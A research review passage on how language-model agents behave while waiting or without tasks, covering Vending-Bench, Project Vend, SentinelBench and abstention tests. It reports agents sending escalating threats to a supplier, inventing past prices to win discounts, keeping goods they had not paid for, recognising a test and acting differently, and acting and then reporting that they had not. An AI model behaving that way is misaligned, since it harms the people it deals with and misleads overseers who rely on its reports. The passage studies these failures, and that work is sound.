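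Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the conversation settled into a state that depended on the model, not the topic. When two different models debated, the conversation usually settled between the states that each model reached when debating itself. The formula predicts both results if each model has its own value of *a* and the topic affects only the first message.

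Drift doesn't require a second chatty model, as a test with nearly constant input shows. Anthropic sent Claude Mythos Preview the message "hi" repeatedly. The model remarked on the repetition for about seven turns, then wrote long stories, newsletters or fun facts. These became more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to single emoji or "hi". Since the user's message never changed, the only new material in the conversation was the model's own replies.

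Feedback explains how a tendency grows but not where it comes from. Two copies of Claude that end up discussing cosmic unity must already lean slightly that way when little else guides them, and that lean comes from the learned prior. Feedback also explains less well the behavior of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents, which mostly went back to files that other people had prepared.

### A bare environment that looks like a test

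Agents with no task may also behave oddly because they infer that somebody is testing them. One of Szeider's Claude Opus 4.1 runs began with "I'm simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter", and Claude Mythos Preview opened one conversation by noting that somebody had set it up to talk to another AI. Both had good reason to suspect a test, since Szeider's instructions mentioned an operator who hosted the system, and few ordinary users connect two copies of a model and tell them to act freely.

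These remarks don't show that the suspicion changed what the agents did. Agents probed less when records were present, perhaps because a working office looks less like a test, but the result fits equally well if they probed only when they had nothing else to look at. Reflection became more common with records, which one wouldn't expect if bare surroundings made agents think about their situation. Kozachek and Srivastava didn't count how often agents mentioned being tested.

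An experimenter could separate these possibilities by keeping the folders nearly empty but telling half of the agents that the folders belong to a real office whose records will arrive the next day. If those agents probed less than the others, the appearance of a test would be a likely cause, but if they probed just as much, the lack of anything to read would be a better explanation.

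## Language-model agents that have to wait

An agent can have a job and still have nothing to do for a while. The delivery company might use a language-model agent to buy spare wheels for its robots. After placing an order, the agent has to wait for days, and nothing it does will make the wheels arrive sooner.

Waiting of this kind is common. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 real-world coding-agent sessions. The median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools. For the rest, it waited for a person's approval, another agent's result or a new instruction, usually for one to ten minutes at a time but sometimes overnight. A model can behave oddly during a wait only if the system keeps calling it, which did not happen in these sessions.

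### The agent loop

A language model produces text only when a surrounding program, often called the harness, sends it text. If the reply contains a command, such as sending an email, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model has to write something every time, even when doing nothing would be best.

An agent learns something new from each result while the world is changing, but it may get the same message repeatedly when nothing changes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) used a harness that sent "Continue on your mission by using your tools" whenever the agent replied without using one. That message is about 10 tokens long, so if the agent writes 90 tokens in reply, 90% of the new text is its own. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, so after 300 such exchanges an agent would see only its standing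 instructions, the repeated message and its own replies. Small tendencies can then grow, as they did when copies of Claude talked to each other.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, found that the agents they studied began to grow more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before they started repeating themselves. They measured predictability by the entropy of the agent's next action, which is lower when the action is easier to predict. Entropy is 2 bits when four actions are equally likely, but 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

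This gives a harness time to intervene. When Duan and colleagues made word choice more random, the share of runs with loops fell from 26.7% to 22.9% for one model and from 13.7% to 8.2% for another. Replacing the history with a summary reduced the share to 24.5% and 9.6%. These agents were working on computer tasks rather than waiting, so the results show how loops develop but not whether waiting causes them.

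### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the testing company Andon Labs, tested whether agents could do a simple job for a long time. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and tell a second agent to stock the machine. Each tool use moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and a separate tool let the agent wait until the next morning. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

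The table gives each model's final worth, including unsold stock, and the average number of days until sales stopped and until the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up. One person also played a single five-hour run.

| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
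| Human | $844 | $844 | Did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, but its shortest run collapsed after about 18 simulated days. The agent treated its goods as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an "Executive Team" and then announced that the business was closed.

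The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, and the agent counted $24 in losses. It took the charges for theft and addressed an email to the FBI's internet crime centre, reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When prompted to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only the FBI could deal with the matter. It later cited the "fundamental laws of reality" as proof that the business no longer existed.

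In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. By message 970 it was writing "I'm begging you. Please, give me something to do. Anything." It offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a vending machine, and asked whether it was trapped in a "digital prison". It then began to narrate its own actions as a story, in which the agent reread an old email and noticed that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock them. It went back to work and made some sales.

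Other runs failed less dramatically. In its worst run, o3-mini tried to wait, but for about 1,300 messages it wrote in ordinary text that it would now move to the next day instead of using the tool to do so. Each failed attempt added another example of the wrong format to its history, which may have made the mistake harder to correct.

### A delivery due later that day

Most of these failures began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although deliveries could come later in the day. The second agent therefore reported an error when it tried to stock the machine, and the first agent set out to solve a problem that didn't exist. It could have recovered by waiting for the email confirming the delivery or by checking the stock again later.

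Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake and checked its stock only once, before the goods came. It then accused the supplier of keeping its money and sent new threats every day. Its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second, and it demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order.

The usual trigger was therefore a misread date rather than quiet, and an error message then seemed to confirm that something was wrong. Quiet often came later, partly because the simulation's clock moved only when an agent used a tool. If an agent gave up and only wrote text, the clock stopped, so no new day could begin, no new email could arrive, and the agent received only the reminder.

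The repeated reminder may have kept the agents from recovering, but Backlund and Petersson didn't test this. They could have continued runs from just after the first mistake, once with the fixed reminder and once with a fresh daily report of cash, stock and deliveries. If the agents recovered more often with the report, the repeated reminder would be part of the cause. Haiku's run suggests that it can't be the whole cause, because Haiku kept using its tools and still became more extreme.

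### The daily fee and the length of the memory

The fee may also have contributed, since the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent objected to it so strongly. Backlund and Petersson tested different fees with GPT-4o mini, using five runs for each. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run within 100 simulated days. Removing it did not increase sales, because the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of working. This suggests that an agent that pays nothing to wait may wait too much, although the experiment used a different model from the one that wrote to the FBI.

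The length of the text doesn't fully explain the failures either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Backlund and Petersson report a correlation of only 0.167 between the last two columns of the table, but without Gemini 2.0 Pro it is about 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run.

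Even the higher figure would not show that a full memory causes sales to stop, because an agent that skips through many days with few messages will take more days both to fill its memory and to fail. Memory size may still matter, since GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 30,000. But agents with only 10,000 tokens also got worse over time.

### Vending machines in 2026

Newer models do far better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the test that runs for a simulated year and adds late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline.

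Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, each from a starting balance of $500. Another recent model, Grok 4.3, ended with $35. The main misconduct that Andon Labs describes in its September tests was aimed at making money in a busy market and did not resemble a breakdown during a wait. For example, Opus 5.5 invented past prices to get discounts from suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

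However, models may now recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and came twelfth. A model trained on accounts of the earlier collapses might avoid them in this test without being any better at waiting in other settings.

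*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some reassurance. In this separate test, one agent runs 20 machines for 180 simulated days, and orders take about three days to arrive. Five recent models made three runs each, and all 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. In one run, Kimi K3 tried to stock machines with goods that were not in the warehouse while an order was still on its way, and the simulator rejected all 49 requests. A similar error had set off the collapses in 2025, but Kimi K3 ended the day and waited for the delivery.

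The agents in AutoVend also get a new report every morning with the date, cash and stock levels, so their input never becomes one sentence repeated over and over. Better models and better input may both have helped prevent collapses, but the test can't separate their effects. Even without collapses, four of the five models earned less than a simple program with fixed rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines completely empty on a quarter of machine-days, so one of its problems was doing too little.

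### Two agents in an office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let agents run a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month, in which a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. One night Claudius claimed to have visited the home address of the Simpsons, a cartoon family, to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. The episode happened overnight, but it grew out of an argument with an Andon Labs employee about a restocking conversation that Claudius had made up. Anthropic could not identify the trigger.

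For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that used the same model. The two discussed business in their own chat channel. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated real or imagined sales of $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes, with each reply outdoing the last. This resembles the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic had seen in conversations without a task.

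Here the agents did have a job, but probably little work at night. But Anthropic doesn't say how many customers were active during these conversations, and it opened shops in New York and London during the same phase, so the agents' workload may not have dropped when it was night in San Francisco. Each agent also had a partner that always replied, which could have kept the conversation going at any hour.

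Anthropic says "more aggressive prompting" eventually solved the problem, but it doesn't give the new wording or the number of such nights before and after the prompting changed. During this phase it also replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5, and in its separate tests no model from the 4.5 generation onwards reached spiritual bliss. The new model could therefore account for some or all of the improvement.

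A harness could also limit such talk directly, for example by allowing the manager three messages a day unless a sale or complaint comes in. Anthropic did not report a test of this. The closest evidence is that copies of Claude Opus 4 stopped early when they could end their conversation, but they were not running a shop. A strict limit could also block an important message, such as a warning that a freezer has failed.

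### Tests in which the right action is none

Most tests of agents reward doing something. However, the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard, a widely used test of whether models choose the right tool, includes an irrelevance category in which no available tool fits the request and the correct response is to call none. When2Call (2025) also tests whether a model can ask for missing information or admit that it can't help, instead of calling a tool. Both mainly test a single decision, whereas a waiting agent has to repeatedly decide not to act.

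In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests with already-fixed bugs, the wording of the instruction affected GPT-5.4 mini even more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini left working code alone fell from 60.5% to 36.5% when it was told to edit the code, and rose to 88.5% when it was told to make no changes if the bug was gone. Giving the model more time to reason had no significant effect.

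Agents also need evidence that the work is done. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and had the agents set up the software themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left working code alone in 50.0% of cases, down from 65.0%.

Permission to do nothing prevented few repairs when the code contained a faulty or partial fix. With permission, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 93.6% of 150 such cases, up from 77.3% without it. But it fixed only 5.3% of these bugs without permission and 2.9% with it.

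*Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses the same kind of task but separates agents that deliberately submit no change from those that run out of steps without deciding. An agent that keeps searching until it runs out of steps has not decided to wait, even if it changes nothing.

An agent may also carry on after receiving information that should make it stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks in which the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output. Some agents acted and then reported that they had not. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the relevant runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

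### Waking only when something changes

A harness can leave the model idle until something happens, instead of repeatedly asking it whether to keep waiting. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. Its 100 tasks take place on imitation websites that change over ten minutes. For example, an agent may have to watch a share price and report when it reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, so the agent should still be watching at the end.

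One version of the agent had a sleep tool, which pauses the agent for a chosen time and then calls it again. The other had a tool called wait_for, which takes a description of the event to wait for and a time limit. While the agent waits, wait_for compares the page with an earlier copy about once a second. If the page has changed, a language model checks whether the event has occurred. The tool wakes the agent only if the model judges that it has or if time runs out.

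The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

| Measure | wait_for | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks completed | 75% | 68% |
| Event never happens (20 tasks) | 95% | 70% |
| Agent only has to watch (38 tasks) | 92% | 76% |
| Agent also has to act (42 tasks) | 50% | 60% |
| Median number of tool calls | 6 | 19.5 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 seconds | 42.3 seconds |

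With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped monitoring early even though it recognised that the event had not happened. An agent that wakes less often has fewer chances to do this. If it has a 2% chance of giving up each time it wakes, it will get through 6 wake-ups 89% of the time but 20 wake-ups only 67% of the time. The agents also slept for very short periods, often 5 to 10 seconds, or not at all. A sleep tool therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved, because the agent still has to choose a sensible pause.

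The gap between wait_for and sleep grew with longer waits. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the agent completed 69% of them with wait_for, at a median cost of $0.48, and 56% with sleep, at a median cost of $4.65.

The wait_for tool does not always help. GPT-5.4 did worse with it on tasks that also required action, such as opening messages to look for an attachment. A tool that watches one page can't detect a change that is visible only after a click. With the older GPT-4o and the small Qwen 3.5 9B, the choice of tool made little difference to success. Both models did very well when the event never happened, but so would an agent that never reported anything. They completed at most 36% of the tasks that required action.

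Waking on events would suit the vending machine, because an agent that slept until the confirmation email arrived could not try to stock the goods too early. Nobody appears to have tested this on Vending-Bench, where agents could wait only until the next morning and then tried to stock goods that had not arrived. The agent would also need a deadline, since a lost parcel never triggers a confirmation. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* similarly proposes a "waiting" state that records which event or deadline should wake the agent, though its main aim is to free computing resources.

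### Letting the harness decide when to stop

A finish command would have let the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent end its run instead of answering reminders about a business it considered closed. But the command would not have corrected the false belief behind the closure, and the agent would have abandoned a business it could still have saved. Agents may also fail to use such a command. In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiments, most agents without a task did not use it.

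*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) suggests why offering the choice may not be enough. In its experiments, agents researched questions using a source that kept returning useless results, which is close to waiting on a world that doesn't change. On one set of questions, the models whose judgements were recorded recognised 97 to 100% of these results as useless. Yet after five such judgements in a row, Qwen3-32B stopped searching and answered in only 6% of cases, and most of the other agents did so in at most 0.4%.

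The agents stopped reliably only when the harness acted on their judgements. Under this rule, each further "useless" judgement raised the probability of answering by 0.15 to 0.17 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the rule, the probability fell slightly. A harness for the wheel-buying agent could similarly have the agent report after each check whether anything has changed, and pause it after several answers of "no". The harness should not end the agent's job, because the wheels may still arrive.
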